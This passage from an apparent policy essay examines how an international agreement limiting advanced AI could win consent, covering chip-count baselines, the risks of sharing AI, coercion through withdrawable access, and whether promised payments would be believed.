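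This argument works only if development stops when a signature is missing. If the chips can keep running under the old rules, an approver can use the same veto to block stricter ones. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the approver with the greatest tolerance for risk would then largely determine how strict the rules are. The Council in the draft superintelligence agreement has a similar weakness. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days if either power objected.

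### Allowances that reward buying chips early

Negotiators could also win consent by letting states keep part of what they already have. Suppose a treaty allows each state to keep half of its AI chips, as counted on a future date. A country with 20 million chips would keep 10 million. If it installed 10 million more before the count, it would keep 15 million, permanently raising its allowance by 5 million.

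A rival with 10 million chips has the same incentive. If both countries install 10 million more, the results are:

| | Chips before the talks | Kept if the count comes after the purchases | Kept if the count uses the earlier total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading country | 20 million | 15 million | 10 million |
| Rival | 10 million | 10 million | 5 million |
| Both | 30 million | 25 million | 15 million |

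The later count lets the two countries keep two-thirds more chips than the earlier one, although neither has broken a rule. Neither can safely hold back from adding chips, because the other would then permanently gain ground on it.

Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 Nvidia H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so buying 10 million would cost more than $300 billion. Few governments would spend that on an allowance alone. But the buyer could use all the chips until the treaty took effect and half of them afterwards. A country that planned to buy them next year anyway would also lose little by buying them now.

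A count dated before the talks would remove this gain, but it may make the treaty harder to sign. It would turn China's shortage of advanced chips, which American export controls helped cause, into a permanent limit. China could reasonably object, as Russia might have objected to a more recent baseline under Kyoto.

One solution is to keep the early count and add a fixed number of chips for the country that is behind. The two governments would still have to bargain over that number, but neither could increase it by installing more chips during the talks.

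Negotiators would also have to measure computing power instead of counting chips. Otherwise a country could install millions of cheap chips before the count and replace them with better ones later. Sales records could help establish how much computing power each country had in the past, though they wouldn't include smuggled chips.

The draft superintelligence agreement would require members to register their large groups of chips within 120 days after it took effect. If negotiators used that register to set allowances, countries could keep buying chips throughout the negotiation and for another four months. The draft offers some protection against later stockpiling, because the Council could limit the number of AI chips made worldwide each year.

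### Sharing AI without spreading its dangers

Offering AI as payment could spread the capabilities that an agreement is supposed to control. Dennis and colleagues cite intrusive surveillance and biological weapons as examples. Once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it. "Atoms for Peace" is a worrying precedent, because India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

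Sharing can also encourage the recipient to compete. A country that is far behind may not think the race is worth entering, but shared chips or technical knowledge could bring it close enough to try. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which some forms of sharing have this effect.

The best reply is to choose benefits that do little to help a recipient build frontier AI. One example is software that finds weaknesses in a hospital's network before criminals do, which protects the recipient and probably its neighbours too. The United States shares satellite-tracking data with China to prevent collisions, though neither trusts the other. Money is more flexible, but a government could spend it on chips.

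A company could also give another country's researchers remote access to a data centre in the company's home country instead of shipping them chips. It could then check what kind of work they were doing and cut them off if they began a prohibited training run. This would make sharing safer for the provider but leave the recipients dependent on a company they might not trust.

### Access that a provider can withdraw

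If a country runs its tax system and hospitals on foreign AI, the provider can threaten to switch them off. The provider could make this threat over issues unrelated to AI safety, such as a vote at the United Nations or a military base. Dennis and colleagues also worry about conditions attached to the offer, such as a requirement to use only the provider's cloud services or a ban on developing competing models.

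Some American policy advice already treats this dependence as useful. In discussing how the Trump administration should replace its predecessor's export rules, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states". Those states have good reason to ask what else they might have to give up.

An agreement cannot remove this power entirely, since it needs some way to withdraw benefits from a member that cheats, but it can limit the grounds for withdrawal. For example, a provider might be allowed to cut off a country that had carried out a secret training run, but not one that had bought fighter jets from China. An independent body could decide whether a violation had occurred, and a country that bought from several providers would lose less if one of them ignored the decision.

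Recipients would be more secure from coercion if they had their own chips and engineers. But they could then more easily leave the agreement and build frontier AI, so protecting them this way makes the first objection harder to answer.

### Whether anyone would believe the promises

The largest payments offered are shares of wealth that AI has not yet produced. A country that stopped developing AI today would have to trust another government to pay it in ten or twenty years, and might have no way to enforce the promise by then.

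The record on foreign aid is discouraging. Dennis and colleagues report that in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN target of giving 0.7 percent of national income. Among companies, OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and promised any excess to a non-profit. By early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop this arrangement to attract investors.

Such doubts can change the earlier example, in which two powers valued shares of the gains from superintelligence at their square roots. The weaker power would accept a guaranteed 4 percent, and the leader wanted 64 percent. If the weaker power thinks the leader has only a 50 percent chance of delivering the promised share, it will want 16 percent, so a deal remains possible. But if it puts that chance below one in three, it will want more than 36 percent, and no deal is possible because the two demands total more than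 100 percent.

Part of the answer is to pay earlier. Dennis and colleagues discuss an international fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. A country with a stake in the fund would receive money as the companies grew. To break the promise, a government would have to take the shares away, which would be more visible than cutting an aid budget. The shares' value would still depend on courts protecting them, and nobody can be sure how well courts would work in a country that controlled superintelligence.

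### What a leader could want from those behind it

Under the draft superintelligence agreement, the United States would give up its technological lead and receive the same seat as China. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade governments to accept such terms.

In Aarne and Petrie's example, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would still ask for payment, but the example treats extinction as no worse than losing the race. Suppose the leader instead values extinction at −1, and still values losing at 0 and the agreement at 1. The race is then worth 0.98 to the leader rather than 1.08, which is less than the agreement, so the leader joins without payment. Whether a leader needs to be paid therefore depends on how much worse than defeat it thinks extinction is, as well as on how likely it thinks extinction is.

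A leader that is less worried will want something more, and China's most valuable offer may be a halt to its own AI development that American inspectors could verify. This would let American companies spend longer on safety work without losing their lead. That offer is worth less to a president who does not want to slow down at all.

Countries without frontier AI can offer help with the supply chain. The Netherlands, for example, could promise to keep chipmaking machines from anyone outside the agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states able to sabotage a rival's AI project already hold a veto over that project. Such a state could offer not to sabotage American data centres, though an American president might see that as a threat.
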